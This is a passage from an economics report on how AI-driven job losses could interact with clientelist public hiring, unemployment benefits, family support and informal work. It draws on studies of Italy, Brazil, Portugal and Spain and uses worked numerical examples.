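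Governments can also hire people because private employers aren't hiring them. Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno studied this in Italy in *Redistribution Through Public Employment* (2001). In the 1990s, public pay there was almost the same across the country, although private pay was much lower in the South.

| 1995 | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.7% | 21.0% |
| Public employees per 100 people in work | 12.4 | 22.1 |
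| Extra pay in public jobs, compared with similar private workers | 12.5% | 26% |

They concluded that about half of the South's public wage bill was in effect a subsidy. It had two parts, the cost of extra jobs and the cost of extra pay:

subsidy = extra jobs × public wage + remaining jobs × extra pay per job

Suppose a southern office employs 100 people at €30,000 each. It would need only 65 if staffed at the same level as a comparable northern office, and similar private workers earn €24,000. The 35 extra jobs cost €1,050,000 (35 × €30,000), and the extra pay for the other 65 workers costs €390,000 (65 × €6,000). Together they make up 48% of the office's €3 million wage bill.

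Offices staffed through patronage may not shrink when AI reduces their work, because their workload never determined how many people they employed. In 1996 Italy's tax service collected 213 trillion lire in the North and 34 trillion in the South, with similar numbers of staff in each. Lower incomes in the South explain only some of the gap.

Public jobs protect the people who get them, and family background helps people get in. Among heads of households in the South, 48.8% of those with a parent who had worked in the public sector also worked there, compared with 23.9% of the others. Alesina and colleagues could not tell how much of this gap came from favours and inside information and how much from growing up in a family that valued secure jobs. People without a public job lose if the state has no money left to hire them, and taxpayers in the rest of the country share the cost.

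Public hiring may also reduce the number of private jobs. If public offices pay 26% more, local firms have to raise wages to compete for the same workers. A later VoxEU analysis of Italy found that areas with larger cuts in public employment seemed to gain private jobs relative to other areas. A government that hired every clerk who lost a job to AI might therefore help fewer people than it expected, although the Italian study covered a period when private firms could still use clerks' skills.

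Public jobs for party supporters can also become scarce just when people need them. In 2015 Alexandre Afonso and two colleagues compared how the main parties in Greece and Portugal handled spending cuts after 2009. They argued that Greek parties fought over the cuts because they depended heavily on public money to reward supporters, while Portuguese parties, which depended on it less, agreed more easily. AI job losses might not cause a debt crisis, but if they reduced tax revenue, a government with many supporters on its payroll could face the same conflict. Applicants without party ties would probably lose out first, because a party loses fewer votes by freezing hiring than by dismissing its own supporters.

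### Insecurity and requests to politicians

Clientelism also depends on people who need favours. To test whether insecurity makes people ask for more favours, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Brazil's dry north-east, where a failed rainy season can leave a family without water. They built household cisterns that store rainwater or water from tanker trucks. Families without a cistern had a reason to depend on a politician's help.

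A trial of cisterns covered 425 clusters of neighbours in 40 municipalities. It had 615 families in the treatment group and 693 in the control group, according to *Is vulnerability a determinant of clientelism?* (Figueiredo, 2021). *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cisterns made families less vulnerable and significantly reduced their requests to politicians for private goods. J-PAL's *Harvesting Rainfall* notes that requests fell most among people likely to be in a clientelist relationship already. The cisterns were also associated with fewer votes for mayors seeking re-election, who usually have the most favours to offer. Other researchers rechecked the data and reproduced the results, according to *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues).

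The trial assigned cisterns to neighbourhoods at random, so it is good evidence that security reduces requests for favours. Applying it to AI assumes that losing a job makes people turn to politicians in the same way as losing their water supply. That is plausible where unemployment benefits are low or missing, but a laid-off accountant in a city may have other sources of help. If the assumption holds, job losses from AI could strengthen mayors who have jobs to give and let them decide who recovers.

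In *Campaign Connections* (2023), Bazzi and Labanca found that people who worked on a winning political campaign in Brazil gained in earnings and employment, especially where informal work was common. A registered public job may be worth most to people whose alternative is work without a contract.

Anti-corruption audits, like reducing insecurity, can weaken clientelist ties. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities at random for such audits, and Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2023), in *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?*, found that the audits reduced campaign handouts, the number of requests citizens made and the number politicians met.

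### How to test for an effect of AI

If patronage affects who loses work to AI, the timing of job cuts in public offices should depend on who governs. A re-elected mayor has supporters to protect, so clerical jobs should survive AI for longer in towns with a lot of patronage. When such a mayor loses, the outgoing party's clerks will leave, as they did before AI. The new mayor may leave their posts empty, because software does the work, or fill them with new supporters, because the posts are still useful as rewards. Patronage theory alone is not enough to tell which is more likely.

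Brazilian employment records could show whether patronage affects who keeps a job when AI can do the work. They list each registered worker's occupation, employer, and dates of hiring and departure. Staff turnover after an incumbent's defeat is already known to be higher in towns with more patronage, according to research on VoxEU. A test could compare towns where the governing party narrowly won the 2024 election with towns where it narrowly lost. In both groups, it would track clerks and receptionists, whose work AI can do, and drivers and cleaners, whose work it mostly can't. The test would also need data on which town halls bought AI systems and when, perhaps from public purchasing records.

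If clerical posts disappeared at the same rate in all these towns, patronage would not be affecting how many jobs AI removes, but it could still affect who keeps the remaining ones. To test that, researchers would need to know which clerks were party supporters, as Colonnelli and colleagues did. If supporters of the winning party kept their posts more often in offices that had bought AI than in those that had not, AI would be making connections more valuable.

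Researchers could run a similar test in Italy by checking whether politicians' relatives are more likely than their colleagues to keep their jobs after a firm adopts AI. To compare countries, they could use the ratings of how far parties rely on clientelism in DALP II (2026), a survey of 1,569 experts on political parties in 94 countries. Experts' impressions are less precise than job records, but they cover many countries where researchers cannot use job records.

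## What does losing a job cost where safety nets are weak?

A clerk who loses her job to software or to a new mayor's supporters also loses pay, and how much depends heavily on where she lives. In October 2026 the media research company Nielsen and the business travel agency CWT announced cuts in Milan affecting more than 230 workers. BusinessOnline's *A Milano, Nielsen e Cwt licenziano a causa della IA* (2026) links the cuts to AI but doesn't specify how many are due to it. These workers' likely losses are easier to estimate, because economists have studied mass layoffs for decades.

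### Measuring the loss

The cost of a layoff is the difference between what a worker earns afterwards and what she would have earned had she kept her job. Suppose a clerk earned €24,000 before her firm dismissed her and earns €19,000 five years later, while a similar clerk who kept his job has gone from €24,000 to €26,000. The layoff has cost her €7,000 a year, not the €5,000 found by comparing her own pay before and after.

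Economists match each dismissed worker with a similar one who was not laid off. They focus on mass layoffs because a firm that dismisses one person may have picked its weakest employee, while a plant that lays off a third of its staff has to let good workers go too.

Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, applied one version of this method to employment records from seven countries. They studied workers aged 50 or under, with at least three years' service, who left a workplace of 50 or more people in a year when it lost at least 30% of its staff. They excluded anyone the employer rehired within five years. They matched each worker with another of the same sex in the same industry who had similar earnings, age and length of service. The matched workers could still leave their jobs in other ways. Some earlier studies compared displaced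 workers only with people who never changed employer, which can double the estimated loss.

| | Earnings loss after 1 year | Earnings loss after 5 years | Fall in the chance of having any work, after 5 years | Share of the wage loss due to lower-paying employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points | 44% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points | 51% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points | 68% |
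| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points | 57% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points | all |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points | 49% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points | 35% |

Five years after losing a job, a worker who had earned €24,000 would be earning about €6,700 a year less in Italy and €2,800 less in Denmark. Most of the gap between the two countries comes from people who are out of work. Assuming they would have earned the average, they account for about 18 percentage points of Italy's 28% loss and 4 points of Denmark's 12%. The rest of each loss comes from lower daily pay and fewer days of work in the year.

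Moving to a lower-paying employer matters less. Some firms pay everyone more than their competitors do for the same work, and workers dismissed from those firms lose that advantage. Five years after being laid off, workers in Italy who had found jobs earned about 6% less per day than their matched counterparts, and about half of that gap came from working for lower-paying firms. Across the three southern countries, moving to lower-paying firms reduced workers' daily pay by 3% to 4.5%.

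Between 15% and 25% of workers displaced in Italy, Spain and Portugal in 2010 had not worked again five years later. In Italy, those who had not returned to work were disproportionately women.

### Does strict dismissal law make job loss more expensive?

France and Sweden have stricter dismissal rules than Denmark, yet their displaced workers lost about as much in earnings as Denmark's. Strict rules alone therefore don't cause large losses. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* (2022), a press release from VATT, the Finnish institute where one of the researchers worked, suggests that labour market policies could narrow the gaps between countries. The comparison covers only seven countries, too few to separate the effect of job-search help from other differences between them.

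In Italy, however, the division between permanent and temporary work seems to add to the cost. Bertheau and colleagues found that Italian losses grew from around 25% in the 1990s to 40% in the 2010s, apparently because displaced workers increasingly ended up in lower-paid temporary jobs.

The study mostly covers insiders. Only 6% of the Italians in it had temporary contracts, and it leaves out people whom firms never hired. Losses also vary widely between workers. In the United States during the boom of 1997–98, according to *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020), displaced workers earned 13% less on average, but 45% of them earned more than they would have in their old jobs. Older men, graduates and people who would have been well paid tended to have the worst losses.

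Losing a job to AI could be harder to recover from than losing one in a plant closure. A clerk whose insurer closes an office can apply to other insurers, but if those insurers are installing the same software, they will need fewer clerks too. This is an inference that none of these studies tests.

### Why a broken work record earns less benefit

The earnings figures include severance pay where the records show it, but not unemployment benefit. Italy's main benefit, known as NASpI, pays 75% of previous monthly pay up to a threshold and 25% of anything above it. Ascom Bologna's *Ammontare trattamento integrazione salariale 2026* (2026) gives this year's threshold as €1,456.72 and the maximum benefit as €1,584.70 a month. For someone who earned €1,800 a month:

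0.75 × €1,456.72 + 0.25 × (€1,800 − €1,456.72) = about €1,178 a month

The amount falls by 3% a month from the sixth month. Benefit lasts for half the number of weeks for which the worker paid contributions in the past four years, and weeks that have already counted towards one claim don't count again. A worker needs at least 13 weeks of contributions to qualify, according to Ecoblog (2026). These rules produce very different totals for four clerks who all earned €1,800 a month:

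| Work record over four years | Benefit lasts | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job throughout | 24 months | €22,600 |
| Temporary jobs totalling 52 weeks | 6 months | €7,000 |
| The same, but an earlier claim used up 26 of the weeks | 3 months | €3,500 |
| One 12-week contract | no benefit | €0 |

The temporary clerks get the same monthly benefit as the permanent clerk, but for a much shorter time, and they are more likely to need it.

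Spain and Portugal also tie unemployment benefits to past contributions. Spain requires 360 days of contributions in the past six years, and that minimum earns four months of benefit. Portugal requires 360 days in the past two years for its main benefit, so a hotel receptionist who works five months every summer never qualifies for it.

Insurance based on past work doesn't cover graduates looking for a first job, because they have made no contributions. Most of the losses that researchers have so far linked to AI come from reduced junior hiring, so this insurance misses many of the people affected.

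### Short-time pay and early retirement

Short-time work pay insures people before they lose their jobs. The employer cuts their hours, sometimes to zero, and a public fund replaces part of the lost pay while the contract continues. In Italy the fund replaces 80% of pay for the missing hours, up to €1,423.69 a month in 2026, or €1,340.56 after a small contribution is deducted. According to Ance's *Ammortizzatori sociali* (2026), a notice from the builders' association, a single cap has applied to all wages since 2022. Someone who earned €1,800 a month can therefore keep 79% of it before deductions, while someone who earned €3,600 can keep only 40%.

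Italy has repeatedly extended these payments for workers at large or failing firms:

- Groups with more than 1,000 employees can use them until the end of 2027, even with hours cut to zero, according to VareseNews (2025).
- Staff of firms that have closed can receive them for up to 12 months in 2026, as Sistema Ratio explains.
- The government has set aside €11.4 million in 2026 for staff on prolonged short-time pay at the steelmaker Acciaierie d'Italia, according to *Circolare numero 1 del 15 01 2026* (2026).

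A temporary worker can receive short-time pay during a contract, but the scheme doesn't oblige the employer to renew that contract. An office that needs fewer clerks can let its temporary contracts lapse and keep its permanent staff with the help of short-time pay from the public fund.

Short-time pay makes sense in a recession, when the work is likely to come back. ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* (2024) warns that job-retention schemes do not solve slow, structural unemployment. A clerk whose work has gone to an AI system may spend a year at home on short-time pay and then lose the job. She would be better off spending that year retraining. In July 2026 Italy put €50 million into job-search help and training for the unemployed and people on short-time pay, according to Italpress' *50 milioni per le politiche attive a favore di disoccupati e cassaintegrati* (2026). That is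 roughly €40 per unemployed person, before counting those on short-time pay.

Older workers who lose their jobs may need income until their pension starts. BusinessOnline's *Angelo, operaio di 64 anni licenziato, senza pensione e Naspi finita* (2026) describes a factory worker whom the car-parts maker GKN dismissed in 2021. His unemployment benefit has run out and his pension does not start until 2029.

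A bank employee of the same age could be much better off, because Italian banks have their own solidarity fund. INPS's *Importi massimi dei trattamenti di integrazione salariale* (2026) sets the maximum for the fund's emergency allowance. The fund can also support staff in their last five years before a pension, with the bank paying.

Suppose a bank no longer needs a 62-year-old clerk who costs it €60,000 a year and can draw her pension at 67. Keeping her until then would cost €300,000. If her early-retirement allowance and pension contributions cost €40,000 a year, retiring her now costs €200,000 and saves the bank €100,000. She loses some income but never has to look for work. The loss of the job falls on whoever would have applied for her post, unless the bank has promised the unions to recruit young people in exchange.

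Governments have done something similar for coal miners. The ILO reports that Spain offered early pensions to miners over 48, and Germany to those over 58, when they closed their mines. But it adds that many countries are restricting early retirement because their populations are ageing, so office workers may not have this option by the time AI replaces them.

### Where severance pay is the main insurance

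The ILO estimates that only 16.7% of unemployed people worldwide received any unemployment benefit in 2023. This was the latest figure available in April 2026, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

| Countries by income | Share of unemployed people receiving benefits, 2023 |
|---|---|
| High | 56.1% |
| Upper-middle | 17.0% |
| Lower-middle | 2.5% |
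| Low | 0.2% |

Emergency payments from the pandemic years still inflate some of these figures. The percentages also leave out people who cannot afford to be unemployed and take whatever work they can find, often informal. The ILO expects there to be 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026, according to a release reposted by eTrade for all.

The ILO found that 101 of 194 countries and territories have no unemployment benefit scheme. In 80 of those, the law provides only separation pay, which the employer usually owes directly. This payment discourages employers from firing workers and is also the only insurance a dismissed worker has.

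Separation pay works badly as insurance. The ILO's *Building Rights-Based Unemployment Protection Schemes* (2025) points out that the whole cost falls on the employer, who often pays late or not at all, especially when the business is closing. The amount also doesn't depend on how long someone is out of work, so a clerk who finds a new job in two weeks gets as much as a colleague who searches for a year.

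A few countries make workers save for their own unemployment instead. But without a common fund, these accounts give the least help to those most likely to lose their jobs, such as young and unskilled workers, because they have had little time or money to save.

### How Brazilian workers spend a lump sum

Brazil combines severance pay with unemployment insurance, and tax records from the state of São Paulo show how people spend the money. Shoppers there can give their ID number to have a purchase recorded, which lets the state check whether shops declare their sales. In *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, Gerard and Naritomi linked these receipts to the job records of about 400,000 workers between 2010 and 2015.

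During those years, a registered worker dismissed without cause received one month's pay as notice and the balance of a savings account, into which the employer had paid 8% of wages every month. The employer also owed a penalty of 40% of those deposits. Ignoring interest, the lump sum after *m* months in the job was:

lump sum = 1 + 0.08m + 0.4 × 0.08m = 1 + 0.112m monthly wages

Compensation for losing a job comes to five months' pay after three years of work and less than two months' pay after eight months. Unemployment insurance also depended on the worker's record. People with more than six months in registered jobs over the past three years received three monthly payments, those with more than 12 months received four, and those with more than 24 months received five.

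The lump sum averaged 4.73 months' pay, and each insurance payment replaced about 75% of a month's wages. A worker who received the average lump sum and five insurance payments therefore got about 8.5 months' pay, or 71% of the old wage over a year.

Few people spread the money out in this way. Spending jumped by about 35% at the layoff and later fell to 14% below its level before the layoff. Food purchases rose too, so people were not just buying long-lasting goods such as fridges. Spending also dropped by 8% to 13% after the last insurance payment, even though workers knew when it would come.

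The receipts leave out rent and most services, and people might ask for more receipts when money is short. But workers fired for misconduct, who received no payments, cut their spending sharply as soon as they lost their jobs, so the payments probably caused the jump. Gerard and Naritomi attribute the jump to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to spending now. Most of the benefit applicants they interviewed seemed aware of the problem and said they would rather not receive all their insurance money at once.

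Monthly payments may therefore protect people better than a lump sum of the same value. But neither reached the informal workers who made up about 35% of private-sector employment in São Paulo.

### Two bookkeepers over twelve months

Two hypothetical bookkeepers in Naples each earn €1,800 a month, spend €1,200 and have €3,000 in savings when AI takes over their work. One has a permanent contract with a large firm, which cuts her hours to zero and puts her on short-time pay. The other works for a chain of shops that pays her in cash. She finds no other work for four months, then gets casual work at €900 a month.

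| | With short-time pay | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Income, months 1 to 4 | €1,341 a month | nothing |
| Income, months 5 to 12 | €1,341 a month | €900 a month |
| Income over the year, before income tax | €16,100 | €7,200 |
| Share of previous pay | 74% | 33% |
| Spending not covered by income | none | €7,200 |

The informal bookkeeper's savings run out in the third month, and by the end of the year she needs another €4,200. If the large firm then dismisses her colleague, that colleague can claim unemployment benefit for up to two years, but the informal bookkeeper cannot claim any. In India, where most workers are informal, her position would be normal.

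### The family as insurer

The €4,200 is most likely to come from relatives. Suppose a couple live with their two children. The mother earns €1,800 a month in a permanent job, the father earns €1,000, and their son earns €800 on a temporary contract. Their daughter is still at school. They pool the €3,600, so each has €900.

| Who loses a job | Family income without benefits | Amount per person | Fall |
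|---|---|---|---|
| Son | €2,800 | €700 | 22% |
| Mother | €1,800 | €450 | 50% |

If the son lost his job while living alone, he would lose his whole income. Living at home, he loses less than a quarter, because his parents share their pay with him. When his mother loses her job, the son and daughter bear part of the loss, although neither has lost any work.

In this family, a dismissal rule that shifts a job loss from the mother to the son reduces the harm to the household. This may help explain why young people with insecure jobs don't always oppose rules that protect their parents. But the rule doesn't help a young temp whose parents are dead, poor or informal workers. If such rules push more of the losses onto young people, the harm from losing a job depends more on family background.

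If the mother qualified for the €1,178 a month in unemployment benefit calculated earlier, losing her job would cut family income by only 17%, less than if her son lost his job and received no benefit. The case for protecting the parent's job at the child's expense is therefore strongest where safety nets are weak.

Family support can also reduce what the state provides. The ILO notes that tax-financed unemployment assistance often goes only to the lowest-income households. A 24-year-old who lives with a working parent may be refused it because the parent earns too much, and so have to keep relying on them.

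Families can also respond by sending someone else out to work, often informally, or by letting the person who lost a job stay at home. The second response could be one reason so many of the Italians who never returned after a layoff were women. The employment records don't show whether they chose not to return.

A family insures its members best when they face different risks. If each parent has a 10% chance of losing a job in a given year, and the risks are unrelated, the chance that both lose their jobs is 1%. If both are clerks whose work the same software can replace, that chance could be close to 10%. A clerk married to a nurse would be better insured against AI than a clerk married to another clerk, even if both couples earned the same.

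## What did trade shocks show about informal work as a refuge?

When neither the state nor relatives can replace lost pay, people take whatever work they can find, which in developing economies is often informal. The best evidence on whether informal work softens a job loss or prolongs it comes from import competition. A tariff cut or a surge in Chinese exports takes customers from some factories, and some regions depend on those factories far more than others, so researchers can compare a clothing town with a farming district in the same country and decade. Import competition also hit countries with large informal sectors, such as Brazil, where informal workers often made up more than half of all workers in the 1990s and 2000s.

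### Brazil's tariff cuts

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil kept foreign goods out with high tariffs and other barriers. In March 1990 a new government unexpectedly scrapped import bans, and by 1995 it had cut the average tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%. Farming had little protection to begin with, while tariffs on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points. The government cut the highest tariffs most, and the pattern of tariffs across industries dated from 1957, so officials are unlikely to have chosen the cuts based on how each industry was doing in 1990.

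Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, measured how hard the cuts hit each region. Their method resembles the one used for robots in German counties, and Petia Topalova had earlier studied India's tariff cuts region by region. They looked only at workers who produce traded goods, meaning those in farming, mining and manufacturing, and gave each industry a weight:

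weight = industry's share of the region's traded-goods workers ÷ share of the industry's costs that are not wages

regional tariff cut = sum of (weight × tariff cut) ÷ sum of weights

Labour-intensive industries count for more in a region's tariff cut because they shed more workers when prices fall. Suppose half of a region's traded-goods workers farm and half make clothes. Farm tariffs stay the same, while a tariff cut lowers clothing import prices by 20%. If non-wage costs are 80% of the total in farming and 50% in clothing, dividing each industry's half of the workers by its non-wage share gives weights of 0.625 and 1. The regional cut is then 20% × 1/1.625, or about 12%. Actual regional cuts ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile of regions to 10.7% at the 90th.

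Dix-Carneiro and Kovak followed 585,078 people aged 25 to 44 who had registered jobs in traded goods at the end of 1989. They compared similar workers in regions whose tariff cuts differed by 10 points. By 2010, those in the region with the larger cut had spent 9.9 fewer months in registered jobs, where the average was 125 months. They had also lost registered earnings worth 1.8 years of their earlier pay.

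In Brazil these losses grew over time, although economists would normally expect them to fade as people move away and firms take advantage of lower wages. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, found that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten. They think investors gradually put their money elsewhere instead of replacing worn-out machines in the hard-hit regions, which made the remaining workers less productive. People did not move to better-off regions in greater numbers.

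Registered job records don't show what people do once they leave registered work, so the researchers used the census, which asks employees whether they hold a signed work card, the proof of a formal job in Brazil. By 2000, a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut had a 3-point larger rise in the share of working-age people without work. Informal work had also grown, but by somewhat less. By 2010 the gap in the share without work had almost vanished, and the rise in the share doing informal work was 5.3 points larger than elsewhere. The growth in informal work was mostly among employees up to 2000 and mostly in self-employment by 2010.

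Dix-Carneiro and Kovak conclude that many people spent years without work before taking informal jobs as a "fallback option". They inferred this path because the census doesn't follow individuals, but they found the same pattern when they tracked groups of people born in the same years. Earlier studies had found no effect of the tariff cuts on informal work, but they mostly compared one manufacturing industry with another, and so missed people who left manufacturing or never entered it.

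### When labour inspectors are close by

Some Brazilian employers can avoid labour taxes by turning a registered job into an unregistered one. Ulyssea and Ponczek (2021), in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade*, put the main taxes at 20% of wages for social security, 9% for payroll taxes and 8.5% for a severance fund. A packer paid 1,000 reais a month costs her employer 1,375 reais. If cheaper imports reduce the value of her work to 1,200 reais, the employer loses 175 reais a month if she stays registered and gains 200 if she works unregistered. Whether she keeps a job may depend on how likely an inspector is to visit.

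Brazil's labour inspectors drive to firms from local offices, so they visit distant firms less often. Ulyssea and Ponczek phoned all 121 offices to find out when each had opened, and used only the 92 that existed before the tariff cuts. For each of 411 regions, they measured the driving distance from the most remote municipality to its nearest office. They then compared the effects of equal tariff cuts in regions near to and far from these offices.

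The table shows the effects by 2000 of a large tariff cut of about 10%. The first two rows cover workers who had not finished secondary school. Lax enforcement means 0.9 inspections per 100 registered firms over five years, and strict enforcement means 17.2.

| | Lax enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of employees without a contract | up 12.1 points | no increase |
| Share of people without work | no increase | up 10.3 points |
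| Registered jobs | more lost | fewer lost |
| Registered workplaces | fewer close | more close |
| Who bears most of the loss | people who go on working without a contract | people with no work, and owners whose plants close |

Registered jobs fell more where enforcement was lax, even though fewer workplaces closed there. If the packer's work had still been worth 1,400 reais, her employer could have afforded to keep her registered, but would have made 375 reais more a month by employing her informally. Lax enforcement thus saved some jobs, but it also cost some workers their registration when their employers would otherwise have kept them registered.

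The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The figures in the table come from a method that uses distance to predict how many inspections a region had. When Ulyssea and Ponczek used the inspection counts directly, stricter enforcement made no clear difference to low-skilled workers. They attribute this to errors in the counts and to the government easing off inspections in regions that the cuts had hit hard. When they used distance directly, they found the same pattern as in the table, but with a smaller gap between regions. Informal employment rose by 10 points far from inspectors and 3 points near them, while the share of people without work barely rose far from inspectors and rose by 3.9 points near them.

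Distance from a labour office may also be a proxy for other things, such as poverty. In a poor, remote region, few people can afford to be without work, so a shock there could raise informal work and leave the number without work unchanged, whatever the inspectors did. The researchers controlled for schooling, the urban share of the population, inequality, public spending and distance to the state capital, which should capture some of these differences between regions. With these controls, the result for informal work held up well, but the result for people without work became only marginally significant.

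### Chinese imports in southern Europe

In Portugal, temporary contracts gave firms a legal way to shrink. *The China Shock and Employment in Portuguese Firms* (Branstetter, Kovak and colleagues, 2019) measured each firm's exposure to Chinese competition by the products it made and the countries it sold them to. Chinese competition hurt Portuguese firms mainly in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain, where exporters lost customers to China, and did little harm in the Portuguese market.

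Between 1995 and 2000, firms with greater exposure were more likely to close, but those that survived did not measurably cut staff, hours or pay. Between 2000 and 2007, exposed firms mostly stayed open and cut staff. Temporary workers accounted for 93% of the cut, and the effect on permanent jobs was close to zero. A firm with average exposure reduced its wage bill by 1.2%, and one at the 95th percentile by about 8%.

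This is some of the clearest evidence for the firing-cost model, in which a firm lets temporary contracts lapse before it pays to dismiss anyone. Portugal's law on permanent staff was among the strictest in the OECD, and the share of jobs on temporary contracts had risen from 10% in 1995 to 22% in 2007. Branstetter's team argues that this rise let firms shrink instead of closing. But Chinese competition was also stronger in the second period, Portugal had adopted the euro by then, and the estimates for the 1990s are less reliable. The records list contract types only from 2000, so they can't show who lost work before then.

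Portuguese temps and Brazilian informal workers both made it easier for firms to survive. Many of the Brazilians kept working for some pay, while the Portuguese temps lost their jobs.

A study of Portuguese workers' careers from 1994 to 2008, which its researchers summarise on VoxEU, found that the harm to workers came from lost export markets. Older workers, less educated workers and women were among those who lost most. Older people can therefore bear heavy losses even where the law protects long service.

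Evidence from Italy counts against the idea that protected workers simply push losses onto others, although part of it supports that idea. Citino and Linarello (2021), in *The impact of Chinese import competition on Italian manufacturing*, found that areas specialising in goods that China also made lost factory jobs between 1991 and 2007, and that other local jobs did not make up for them. Across Italy, the loss was roughly 143,000 jobs, compared with 5.1 million people in manufacturing in 1991.

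They also followed about 700,000 people who had steady factory jobs in 1991. Those in exposed industries were more likely to leave their employer, but they spent no more time out of work than similar workers and earned no less. Many moved to service jobs that required few qualifications, sometimes in other parts of the country. Citino and Linarello found no sign that dismissal law had limited the job losses. Exposed industries used short-time work pay more after 2001, but too little to explain why the losses were small.

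If exposed areas lost jobs but their established workers did not lose income, other people must have borne the loss. They were most likely people whom firms there would otherwise have hired, as in the German plants that bought robots. The study cannot confirm this, because it followed only people with steady jobs who were aged 21 to 39 in 1991. Forlani, Mendolicchio and Sechi (2026), in *The Gender Side of Trade Shocks*, come closer to identifying who lost out. They report that the effects in Italy were concentrated in industries that employed many women on insecure contracts, although their preliminary draft does not give the size of these effects.

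Spain lost almost 14% of its manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports, compared with 1% to 4% in Italy, France, Germany and Norway, according to Citino and Linarello. *Import competition from China and unemployment* (Donoso, Martín and Minondo, 2014) found that competition from China raised Spanish workers' risk of unemployment by between 9% and 44% but had no effect on manufacturing wages. The researchers explain Spain's large losses by arguing that employers have to cut jobs to save money when wages cannot fall. Their study of Spanish provinces, *Do differences in the exposure to Chinese imports lead to differences…?*, found that jobs outside manufacturing made up for the losses in exposed provinces between 1999 and 2007.

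Those years ended just before the financial crisis. In Italy too, the economy was creating jobs, and unemployment fell to 6% in 2007. Factory workers who had to find new jobs in a shrinking economy would probably have done worse.

### A cushion or a trap?

Suppose two Brazilian packers each earn 1,000 reais a month when cheaper imports arrive. An inspector visits one plant regularly, so it dismisses its packer. Under the rules of the early 2010s, that packer receives severance and unemployment insurance worth about 8.5 months' pay. The other plant keeps its packer on without a contract at 700 reais a month.

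| Total received after | Dismissed, no new job | Kept on informally |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | up to 8,500 reais | 4,200 reais |
| 12 months | 8,500 reais | 8,400 reais |
| 24 months | 8,500 reais | 16,800 reais |

Informal work becomes better than being without work only after about a year. Many people in the hard-hit regions seem to have been without work for much longer than that, so an informal job would have cushioned their loss. Informal pay in those regions had also recovered by 2010, after falling by about 4% relative to other regions in 2000.

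The main evidence for calling informal work a trap is that, two decades after the tariff cuts, it was still growing in the regions that had lost most, and people there who had once held registered jobs were falling further behind. In the model in *Trade and Informality in the Presence of Labor Market Frictions and Regulations*, by Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues, small, unproductive firms escape more taxes and rules than large ones, which can keep workers in firms that make poor use of them.

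But a region with few registered jobs would have a lot of informal work even if nobody were trapped in it. Evidence from Vietnam suggests that people leave informal work when they can. *The Distributional Impacts of Trade*, a World Bank report, says that a trade agreement with the United States raised Vietnam's exports and moved workers from informal to formal manufacturing. In Mexico, import competition drew women into informal self-employment. According to Forlani and colleagues, the study that found this describes the shift as a way of coping that did lasting harm to careers.

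Strict enforcement might eventually produce more registered jobs than lax enforcement, which would strengthen the case for it. Ulyssea and Ponczek cannot show this because their data end in 2000, and they regard the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of research, finds that inspecting unregistered firms is the most effective way to reduce informal work, while forcing registered firms to put every worker on the books can raise unemployment. Brazil's labour inspectors carry out the second kind of enforcement.

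### Why clerks may not find the same refuge

Imports reduced the value of the packer's work, but a cheaper, unregistered packer could still be worth employing. AI instead gives the employer another way to get the work done. If software does a clerk's job for 300 reais a month, taking her off the books only cuts her cost from 1,375 to 1,000 reais, still more than three times the cost of the software. Informal work could save her job only if AI did part of it and the remaining tasks were worth at least 1,000 reais.

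A clerk who loses her job to software may also struggle to find informal work that uses her skills. In Brazil, most of the growth in informal work was in traded goods, the same part of the economy that had lost registered jobs. A sewing machinist whose factory closed could sew for an unregistered workshop. The clerk could offer to keep a small shop's books for cash, but the shop can use the same software as her old employer. She would probably have to sell food or drive a taxi, and her office experience would count for little in those jobs.

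Ulyssea and Ponczek found that workers who had finished secondary school, as most clerks must, did not move into informal jobs after the tariff cuts, whether inspectors were near or far. But Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, who count the self-employed as informal workers, found similar effects at every level of education. If Ulyssea and Ponczek are right, informal work may protect displaced clerks much less than it protected factory workers. Clerks also tend to work in cities, where inspectors are probably closer.

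The Brazilian studies also show how people can lose from the disappearance of jobs they never held. Workers who had registered jobs in shops and services in 1989 spent 5.7 fewer months in registered work by 2010 if their region had a 10-point larger tariff cut. Most of that loss came from factory jobs they would otherwise have moved into later. Clerical work has been a similar route into registered employment for people who finished school but had no connections. If AI closes that route, a shop assistant who would have become a receptionist may stay in the shop or turn to informal work, even though no employer has dismissed her.

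## How does AI reach workers in developing economies?

Receptionists and clerks make up a smaller share of the workforce in poor countries than in rich ones, because more people farm, sell goods or work with their hands. Generative AI can therefore replace a smaller share of workers there. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), which presents the bank's latest World Development Report, AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs AI could make much more productive are closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%.

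The jobs at risk are among the best that poorer countries have. Workers can also lose them when a client abroad automates the work and ends the contract, even if no local employer buys an AI system.

### Who holds the replaceable jobs

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study by ILO and World Bank researchers, separates jobs that AI could replace from jobs it could assist. It classifies each occupation by the average AI score of its tasks and how much those scores vary.

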